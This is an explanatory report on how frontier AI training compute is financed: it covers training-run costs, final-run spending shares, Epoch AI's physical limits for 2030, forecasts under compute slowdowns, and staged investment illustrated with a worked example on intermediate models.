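# Financing large-scale AI computing and the evidence from intermediate models

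## What frontier computing costs and who pays for it

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialized computer chips, and the companies that develop these systems need more chips for each generation. Computing makes up about half the cost of developing a leading model, and researchers' pay is the second-largest part, according to *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry. Someone has to provide this money before the new model exists, so the best evidence on whether it will be well spent comes from existing models. This makes it hard to study the financing of AI computing separately from the results of AI models.

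A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model. Software feeds the model text, images and other data, and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, says the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Those chips have to work together, and a cluster is the connected chips plus the buildings and power they need to run.

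Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The largest runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP. The first such run in Epoch AI's records produced Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Computing per run for frontier models, those among the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026.

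An intermediate model is smaller than the largest one under consideration, and its results inform the decision whether to pay for the larger one. It can still be very large. Grok-3 was a frontier model when it was released, and it was also an intermediate model for anyone considering a training run ten times its size.

### Four costs that are easy to confuse

Headlines about "the cost of AI" can refer to at least four different quantities, and the largest is more than a thousand times the smallest.

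The purchase price of a cluster covers chips, buildings and power equipment, and is paid mostly up front. The amortized cost of a run is the share of that price assigned to the few months the cluster spends training one model. A developer's yearly spending on research computing covers all of that year's runs and experiments, including unsuccessful ones. The total capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, also covers machines that only answer customers' requests. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle passed $400 billion in 2025 and is on track to exceed $800 billion in 2026.

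Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, also priced a single campus, which makes the first two costs concrete. His campus draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. Cooling and other overhead take a sixth of the power. The rest runs some 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 system at about $4 million a rack, and since each rack holds 72 chips, the campus has roughly 84,000 of them. The bill comes to about $8.2 billion:

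- $5.6 billion for the IT equipment, mostly the racks
- $2.2 billion for the data center itself
- $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure

Five such campuses make a gigawatt, at about $41 billion. The largest AI data centers are now approaching that size.

Now suppose a developer uses every machine on the 200-megawatt campus for a three-month run. Charging the run with the full $5.6 billion would be a mistake, because the equipment still works afterwards. Spread evenly over five years, it costs $1.12 billion a year, and three months is a quarter of a year:

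$5.6 billion ÷ 5 × 3/12 = $280 million

So the run costs a twentieth of the equipment and about 3.4 percent of the whole campus.

The cost of the run depends heavily on how long the equipment is expected to keep its value. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports from company filings that large technology companies write off their servers over five to six years. Some investors think that is too slow for AI chips. The run costs $233 million if the equipment is written off over six years and $467 million if over three. The building and the power connection last longer than the chips, and would add about $33 million if written off over an assumed twenty years. Electricity and staff are additional costs.

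The $280 million figure rests on a bigger assumption, that somebody has useful work for the machines in the other 57 months. If nobody does, the owner has spent $8.2 billion to train one model. This is the main reason to distinguish the purchase price from the amortized cost. A developer can judge a run by its amortized cost, but whoever builds the campus has to raise the full purchase price and estimate demand years after the run ends.

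### What one run costs now

Most developers rent their chips, so their cost per run is a rental bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate it from the size of the run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The Nvidia H800, the chip in Denain and Wu's calculation, peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilization, meaning the run achieves a quarter of that speed in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu allow utilization to vary from 15 to 35 percent for this kind of training, and the price from $1.50 to $3. At the extremes, the same run costs $120 million or $560 million, so an outsider who knows the exact size of a run can still be wrong about its cost by about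 a factor of two in either direction.

When the amount of computation in a training run is unknown, analysts can estimate its cost from the number of chips, the number of days and the hourly price per chip. Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, with estimates of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and the same range of hourly prices per chip. Values near the middle of these ranges (65,000 chips, 120 days, $2 per chip per hour) give a cost of about $375 million.

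For frontier runs in general, Bengio and colleagues give a computing cost of about $500 million, and $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Their evidence stops in late 2025, and costs are rising quickly. *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which would raise $500 million to about $1.75 billion by late 2026. At the slower rate of 2.4-fold a year, which Epoch AI measured in 2024 over the period since 2016, the cost would be $1.2 billion. The same 2024 study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

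Direct estimates for 2026 are lower, but also less complete. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and puts its cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it could easily be missing a very expensive run by a secretive developer. Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, gave a much higher figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for training a frontier model, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He did not explain how he reached that figure, which looks more like the cost of a year of research computing than of a single run.

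The most expensive runs of 2026 probably cost between $500 million and $2 billion, though the upper half of that range is extrapolated. The trend is also uneven from one release to the next. GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI thinks the total computing for GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

### Why the final run is the smaller part

The training run that produces a released model comes after a long search. Researchers first test ideas on small models, repeat the promising tests at larger scale, generate artificial training data and train some models that nobody outside the company sees. Some of this work is insurance, because a developer can afford many $1 million tests to find a design flaw before it spoils a $500 million run.

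According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training, and another $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million. These totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The $5 billion also depends on Epoch AI's guess about how OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years.

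A result from one company in one year could be a fluke. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their research computing, which let Denain and Wu repeat the analysis.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
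| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final training run accounts for a minority of spending in every row, but with only three companies and wide error bars, the differences between rows mean little. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's figures fit that expectation but Z.ai's don't, and even MiniMax's final-run share drops to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. The final run's share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting than a big run does.

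The pattern held in 2025, when OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research computing and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $4.1 billion. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the final runs behind that year's releases cost less than a tenth of each sum, or under $830 million in total at OpenAI and under $410 million at Anthropic. Most of the estimates for individual runs are low-confidence, but they would have to be far too low for final runs to account for most of the spending.

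The price of the final training run is a poor guide to the cost of developing a new model. A developer that can raise $500 million for the run but not several billion for the surrounding work probably can't stay at the frontier. Yearly spending is also growing faster than the cost of single runs might suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Research and inference each took about half of the 2025 budget. If the split were the same in 2026, research computing alone would cost about $25 billion. Sales have to cover these costs eventually, but until they do, the money has to come from outside sources.

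### Who decides what

Developers decide what to train, when to start and how to divide their chips between research and paying users. Most don't own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so their managers have to compete for them with cloud customers and other products.

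The distinction between companies that rent computing and those that own it is becoming less clear. Anthropic rents from the rocket company SpaceX, which also trains its own models, under an agreement that could be worth tens of billions of dollars over three years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers and spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to coverage of its stock market listing filing in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the same filing. Either figure is over a hundred times what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025.

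Hyperscalers decide how much capacity to build or lease, and for whom. Their credit also helps finance it. A young AI company would struggle to borrow billions against a building full of chips, but a lender will accept a long lease signed by Microsoft as backing for a loan. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that frontier developers in effect get their infrastructure through the hyperscalers' balance sheets and credit ratings. Specialist data center companies and investment funds often own the buildings and collect the rent.

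Chipmakers decide how many chips to make and which customers get them first. Nvidia designs the racks in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, but manufacturing is far more concentrated than design. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). When TSMC has no spare capacity, even developers who can pay have to wait.

Lenders, such as banks and private credit funds, decide how much to lend, at what interest rate and on what conditions. They do not share in the profits if a model succeeds, so they care most about who has signed the lease and how much the equipment would sell for if the tenant left. Some lend directly to developers. In August 2026, Anthropic was about to finalize a revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow and repay money as needed.

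Shareholders bear losses first and keep what is left after everyone else is paid. They rarely vote on a particular campus, but they influence the company by electing its directors and through the share price, which determines how cheaply it can raise more money. Anthropic's shareholders will have less say than usual because the founders hold a special class of share that, on Mowshowitz's reading, lets them largely run the company indefinitely. New investors can refuse to buy shares, but they can't make the founders train a smaller model.

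## What could be built by 2030 and why willingness to pay matters

In 2024, when the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, Epoch AI asked what would stop that growth first. Its study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, covers four physical limits: electric power, chip production, training data, and latency, the small delays that add up as a cluster works through a run. For each limit, the study estimates the largest run that a single developer could complete by the end of the decade. It assumes that the run would last two to nine months and that the developer would get only 10 to 40 percent of the available chips and power, with the rest going to rivals and other uses.

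A training run possible by 2030 was estimated at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the roughly 2 × 10^25 used to train GPT-4. Training compute grew by the same factor between GPT-2, which could produce only rudimentary text in 2019, and GPT-4.

### Four physical limits

The ranges below are Epoch AI's 80 percent confidence intervals. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2024. A token is a word or part of a word.

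| Limit | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is the tightest limit. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a power demand of 27 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but it wouldn't need 5,000 times the power. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long:

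27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

A six-gigawatt training run would use about as much power as six large aluminum smelters. To see whether a developer could get that much, Epoch AI projected that American data centers would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would use 60 of those, and the best-supplied AI company could put about 26 percent of the remaining 30 into one run. That is about 8 gigawatts across several sites, which is enough for the run but doesn't leave much to spare.

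More spending could increase the power supply, up to a point. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, and Epoch AI expected power to cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips. But transmission lines take about ten years to build, and new power plants were waiting around five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI therefore assumed only the supply that utilities and analysts already forecast.

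Chip production allows a somewhat larger run. The bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. In the middle case, one developer could train on 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

The data limit follows from a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter, or weight, and developers get the most from their computing with about 20 tokens per parameter. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens, which suits a model with 25 trillion parameters:

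6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP

So text alone would not provide enough data. But the possible size of a training run grows with the square of the data, so tripling the data with images, video and audio would allow a run nine times larger. How much a language model learns from video is very uncertain, which is one reason the range for data is so wide. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models generate. Using synthetic data might remove the data limit altogether, but it would roughly double the computing needed.

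Latency is a more distant concern. Training software updates a model after each batch of data and can't start the next batch until the current one has passed through every layer of the model. Bigger models have more layers and need more batches, so above some size, a training run couldn't finish within nine months even with unlimited chips. Epoch AI's range for that size starts at 15 times the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run.

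The overall result lands almost exactly on the existing trend. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of fourfold growth give:

5 × 10^25 × 4^6 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Nothing physical had to interrupt the trend before 2030, then, but somebody would have to pay for it.

### The question Epoch AI left open

Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for the training run would cost around $200 billion. Training for three months at 40 percent utilization would take 30 million H100-equivalents. If chips improve by 44 percent a year, 3.4 million 2030 chips could do the same work. If prices rise by 10 percent a year from $30,000, each of those chips would cost about $53,000, for a total of $180 billion. A run twice as long would need half as many chips.

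With the hardware amortized over five years, the run would cost about $9 billion, less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. Epoch AI said that spending on this scale was plausible, but it placed investment decisions outside the scope of the study and didn't predict whether anyone would raise the full $200 billion.

Epoch AI described what might persuade investors. Scaling from GPT-4 towards a "GPT-6 equivalent," with better algorithms and more refinement after the main training run, could provide evidence of large returns. The signs it said to watch for include a model like GPT-5 earning over $20 billion within a year of its release, and AI that fits into existing work, operates browsers and virtual machines, and works independently in the background.

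Product names no longer match the sizes Epoch AI had in mind. The AI news site Transformer points out in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that each GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5 broke the pattern. On the old pattern, a GPT-6 equivalent would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4, which is the 2 × 10^29 run itself. Its results would come too late to justify funding it, so backers who want evidence first have to get it from models perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of that size.

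The sign about independent agents has largely appeared. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Early testers at the engineering newsletter Latent.Space reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could deploy and debug entire systems and stay coherent over billions of tokens of work. The revenue sign is harder to check because developers usually report sales for the whole company, so analysts such as Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, follow company revenue instead.

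### How much of $60 trillion a developer could capture

Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Epoch AI argued that if AI could effectively substitute for them, investing trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that sum would make economic sense. In an economy of today's size, $60 trillion is roughly the most that could be captured each year, but Epoch AI added that full automation could make the economy grow ten times faster or more.

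The weak step is the one from wages to revenue. Companies will replace workers with AI mainly where it costs less, and when several developers sell similar models, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them. Customers then keep most of the gain. A lot of work is also physical. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI cites an estimate that people could do 34 percent of American work tasks remotely, and a test in which AI agents did short research engineering tasks for about a tenth of human wages. With those figures, and the arbitrary assumption that AI takes over half of all remote work, the prize shrinks quickly:

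$60 trillion × 34% × 50% × 10% ≈ $1 trillion a year

This is only an illustration. The 34 percent is probably too high for poorer countries, while customers would buy more AI labor if it were cheap. But $1 trillion, shared among all developers, is far less than $60 trillion.

Automation also adds less to output than the wage bill suggests, because tasks depend on one another. A software company that doubles its programming but not its sales effort probably won't double its revenue. In Epoch AI's model of the economy, which accounts for this dependence, doubling output in half of all remote tasks raises GDP by 6 to 10 percent, and doubling it in a tenth of them raises GDP by 1 to 2 percent.

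An appendix to the 2024 study shows a similar gap between what AI is worth and what a developer can charge for it. Epoch AI considered a society that could reach full automation in 20 years instead of 30. At a discount rate of 2 percent, people should be willing to give up 26 percent of their consumption every year until automation arrives, or about $4.7 trillion a year in the United States. The calculation assumes that consumption then becomes infinite. Even if one accepts that assumption, the estimate measures the benefit to everyone, and lenders can collect only from what developers earn.

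Still, developers need only a small share of the $60 trillion. A $200 billion cluster written off over five years costs $40 billion a year before electricity, interest and research. That is less than 0.1% of the total, so the argument holds even if the $60 trillion figure is cut substantially. Timing looks like the bigger problem. Epoch AI notes that e-commerce sales took about a decade to match what IT companies had invested in 1999, and AI chips lose their value much sooner.

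### What could break the trend

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP on clusters that cost about $200 billion. A shorter companion piece, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives a more cautious figure of over $100 billion. Google DeepMind, which would use such clusters, commissioned *AI in 2030*, but Epoch AI states that the views are its own, and they are close to those it published in 2024.

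In 2024, Epoch AI worked out what was feasible, but in 2025 it extended past trends and looked for reasons they might end. The amortized cost of frontier training runs had been growing two- to threefold a year, and the purchase price of the leading clusters had been growing 1.9-fold. Five years of 1.9-fold growth would raise the price of a leading cluster from $8 billion to about $200 billion.

Epoch AI sees three credible reasons for a break in the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or power, and a new way of developing AI, such as automating much of the research. It finds some other common arguments less convincing. Better algorithms could reduce the need for computing, but training runs have kept growing while algorithms improved. Serving customers could take chips away from training, but better training also makes each chip that serves customers more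 useful. Epoch AI also found little sign by 2025 that larger models had stopped improving.

If progress stalled, investors might retreat undramatically. Companies could keep selling models at roughly their existing level and stop buying bigger training clusters. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because developers' revenue was growing about threefold a year, so they would see evidence of value at each stage. This reasoning is partly circular, because investment continues as long as capabilities and revenue keep growing, but Epoch AI forecasts that growth by assuming that investment continues.

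### Where the largest runs stand in late 2026

The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to a December 2026 post by Our World in Data, a research site that publishes Epoch AI's estimates. Fourfold growth a year from the 2024 starting point would have given 8 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026, so the record is slightly ahead of the path to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Reaching that level would take growth of about 3.8-fold a year for four more years.

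The match is less reassuring than it looks because recent growth was slower than the path requires. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times what the path required at that point. The record then less than doubled in the 14 months before GPT-6 Astra.

The estimates are also rough. In the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI puts the margin of error at a factor of 3 for its most confident estimates and a factor of 31 for its speculative ones. If GPT-6 Astra used a third of the estimated computing, the required growth would be fivefold a year. The error could easily be in the other direction, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

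Chip supply has grown less than fourfold a year. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grow faster than supply, each new one has to use a larger share of the world's chips.

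In 2025, a frontier run used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If the computing used per run grows fourfold a year, that share would reach about 7 percent in 2030 with capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, or about 26 percent with capacity growing 2.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's work used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. At the slower rate of capacity growth, one developer would need a much larger share than that for a single run, and would have to outbid others for it.

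Developers can't rely on longer training runs to make up the difference. Longer runs contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but beyond about nine months they stop making economic sense, partly because a rival that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, but by the time of its 2025 report, run lengths seemed to have settled at around two months. Either way, more of the growth would have to come from buying chips.

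### What slower growth would mean for AI progress

Computing could grow more slowly if investors hesitate or larger clusters take longer to build. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures progress using the time horizon defined by METR, an AI evaluation organization: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with 50 percent reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

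In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training computing C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing of their own, E. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ for how much extra experiments help:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research computing. Since the time horizon and research computing had both been growing at steady rates, they conclude that one growth rate is a fixed multiple of the other:

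growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research computing

If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

One analysis uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays the projected arrival of agents that complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

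A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. Suppose growth halves two years from now. A milestone 42 months away on the old trend will then still need 18 months of progress, which will take 36 months at the slower rate, so it will arrive 18 months late. A milestone 70 months away will arrive 46 months late.

The evidence for a fixed multiple is decent but limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope between computing and time horizon (both on logarithmic scales) explained 91 percent of the variation within these families, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its computing. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. If that flattening is real, delays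 get longer, and one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

A lot also depends on the assumption that computing limits research on algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing would still slow growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI systems that do research could matter far more. If they can improve algorithms without many more chips, progress might speed up even as computing slows, which the model rules out by assumption. That assumption was easier to accept in 2025 than it is now that Latent.Space has found that GPT-6 Astra could choose and train models, label data and direct other AI agents.

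The starting point probably needs updating too. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, a score that Bogaart and colleagues say is above the earlier trend. An index score doesn't convert directly into a time horizon, but this one suggests that agents are ahead of where a forecast from 2025 would put them. A head start shortens the delays, so if the first milestone in the example were one doubling closer, it would arrive 11 months late instead of 18.

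The model also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year. GPT-6 Astra used only 47 times as much raw computing as GPT-4, less than half of the old hundredfold step to a "GPT-5 equivalent." But three and a half years of algorithmic progress at that rate would multiply this by about 80, for a total of nearly 4,000. That is much closer to the 10,000-fold step to a GPT-6 equivalent, although the low end of the confidence interval gives a total of only about 500. Backers may already have seen much of the evidence Epoch AI had in mind, from a run less than a hundredth the size of the one they would be asked to fund.

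## Investing in steps and learning from each model

A developer considering a $200 billion cluster can first build one a tenth of that size, train a model on it, and find out what the model can do and what customers will pay for it before deciding about the rest. Economists call this staged investment, which means paying for a project in steps and deciding after each step whether to continue. The early steps take money and time, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much the developer learns from them and how much it would lose if a large cluster fell short of expectations.

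### Why firms wait and why they experiment

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* that when a firm can postpone an investment but can't undo it, it should sometimes wait even if the expected return exceeds the cost, which is the usual test for investing. By building now, the firm gives up the chance to learn more and then decide not to build. That chance is valuable, much like a stock option, so the expected profit has to be large enough to make up for losing it.

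If a developer could always resell a cluster for what it had paid, a mistaken purchase would cost little and there would be less reason to wait before buying. AI clusters aren't that easy to sell, but they still have value to others. An owner with spare chips can rent them to a competitor, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. This works best when only one developer has misjudged its needs. If overall demand for AI fell short, every owner would be looking for tenants at the same time.

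Waiting also helps only if someone produces the missing information, and finding out what a larger model can do requires training one. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) analyzes projects in which a firm pays in stages, learns about the final benefit as it spends, and can stop at any point. It shows that an early stage can be worth funding even when committing to the whole project at the start would lose money on average. The early stage provides information, and the firm can avoid most of the later cost if the results are bad.

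In *Optimal Learning and New Technology Bubbles*, Johnson (2007) considers a new technology whose returns to scale are unknown. Investors can learn how well returns hold up at a large scale only by investing at that scale, so it can be rational to spend more than they would if they already knew the returns. If the returns turn out poor, the episode looks like a bubble. A crash in AI investment therefore wouldn't by itself show that investors had been irrational.

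Companies that buy AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a small pilot or wait. The paper is theoretical and its author is an investor, but two of its results also apply to clusters. When the range of possible outcomes widens but the average stays the same, pilots and waiting become more attractive, while the value of full deployment doesn't change. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

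Tewari also repeats a warning from management research that a sequence of decisions isn't automatically an option. It is one only if the firm can stop at a limited loss and has a real decision to make later. A developer that signs a long lease on the big cluster before its intermediate model is finished has given up much of its freedom to stop.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering a $100 billion cluster. With probability 0.3 the cluster will return $400 billion, and otherwise it will return nothing. (The numbers are invented, and all returns are in present value as of the day construction starts.) Building at once is worth:

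0.3 × $400 billion − $100 billion = $20 billion

The developer could instead spend $10 billion on an intermediate model first. The model's results give a signal, good or bad, about whether the cluster would succeed. Suppose the signal is right 80 percent of the time, whether the truth is success or failure. A good signal can then come about in two ways:

- The cluster would succeed and the signal is right: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
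- The cluster would fail and the signal is wrong: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The total probability of a good signal is 0.38. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of success after a good signal as the share of that total in which the cluster really would succeed:

0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

At those odds, the cluster returns about $253 billion on average, for an expected profit of $153 billion. After a bad signal, the chance of success is only 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 10 percent. Building would then lose $61 billion on average, so the developer stops. The whole plan is worth:

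0.38 × $153 billion − $10 billion ≈ $48 billion

That is more than twice the value of building at once. But the advantage disappears if the signal is right only 60 percent of the time.

| | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good signal | 38% | 46% |
| Chance of success after a good signal | 63% | 39% |
| Expected profit from building after a good signal | $153 billion | $57 billion |
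| Chance of success after a bad signal | 10% | 22% |
| Expected profit from building after a bad signal | −$61 billion | −$11 billion |
| Value of the staged plan | $48 billion | $16 billion |

With the weaker signal, the developer gains only $6 billion by following the results instead of ignoring them. That is less than the $10 billion cost of the intermediate model, so building at once is the better plan. The two plans break even when the signal is right 62.5 percent of the time. Below about 56 percent, the developer would build even after a bad signal, so the results would not affect the decision. The reliability of a real signal depends on what the developer measures and how far it has to extrapolate.

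Time matters too. If the second stage comes two years later, a 10 percent discount rate reduces its value by a factor of 1.1², or 1.21. In the 80 percent case:

$58 billion ÷ 1.21 − $10 billion ≈ $38 billion

The staged plan is still much better than building at once. If discounting were the only cost of waiting, the wait would have to last about seven years before building at once became the better choice. But a rival that builds in the meantime could take part of the $400 billion, and then even a short wait might cost too much.

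The averages don't show the large difference in risk. A developer that builds at once loses $100 billion in 70 percent of cases. With the 80 percent signal and no delay, it loses $10 billion in 62 percent of cases and $110 billion in 14 percent, and it gains $290 billion in the remaining 24 percent. Large losses are less frequent with the signal, but in 6 percent of cases the developer gives up on a cluster that would have succeeded.

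### When the early step is worth more or less

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the signal at 80 percent.

| Assumption | Build at once | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $20 billion | $48 billion |
| Chance of success is 20% | −$20 billion | $22 billion |
| Return is $1.2 trillion with probability 10% | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| A failed cluster sells for $40 billion | $48 billion | $54 billion |
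| The intermediate model earns back its cost | $20 billion | $58 billion |
| Return is $4 trillion | $1,100 billion | $1,090 billion |

The second row is Roberts and Weitzman's case, in which building the cluster outright is a bad investment but building the intermediate model is still a good one. In the third row, the prize is larger but less likely, so the average return stays the same while the early step becomes more valuable, as in Tewari's model.

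The advantage of investing in steps depends strongly on the resale price. If the owner can resell a failed cluster for $40 billion, most of that advantage disappears, because the mistake that the signal helps to avoid costs much less. This assumes that the cluster fails for reasons specific to its owner. A general slump in AI would lower the resale price just when the owner needed to sell.

Real intermediate models also bring in revenue, so the fifth row is probably closer to the truth than the first. If the intermediate model pays for itself, the staged plan is worth $26 billion even with the 60 percent signal, compared with $20 billion for building at once.

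Staging no longer makes sense in the last row, where the possible return is 40 times the cost and a 10 percent chance of success is enough to justify the cluster. The developer would build it even after a bad signal from the intermediate model, so spending $10 billion on that model would be a waste.

Delay can also save money because chips improve. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If IT equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost, as on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, the same cluster would cost about $72 billion after two years. The delayed plan would then be worth about $47 billion, recovering nearly all the value lost by waiting. Shortages can temporarily reverse this effect, and in 2026 the price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent.

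### Tenfold steps and longer waits

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that investing in steps would soon slow the growth of AI computing. They expected investors to go up in tenfold steps and check the returns after each one. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster had already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold increase from there, though possible in theory, would cost at least $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

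Scaling up in tenfold steps is an inexpensive way to guard against a bad investment. If each cluster costs ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier clusters together cost about 11 percent as much as the latest. If each costs only twice as much, the earlier clusters together cost about as much as the latest. However, a result from a tenth of the next cluster's scale is a weaker guide to what that cluster will produce than a result from half its scale.

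The larger cost of going in steps may be time. Lead time is the time from the decision to build computing capacity to the use of a model made with it. Edelman and Ho estimate how it grows with a developer's investment in computing:

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
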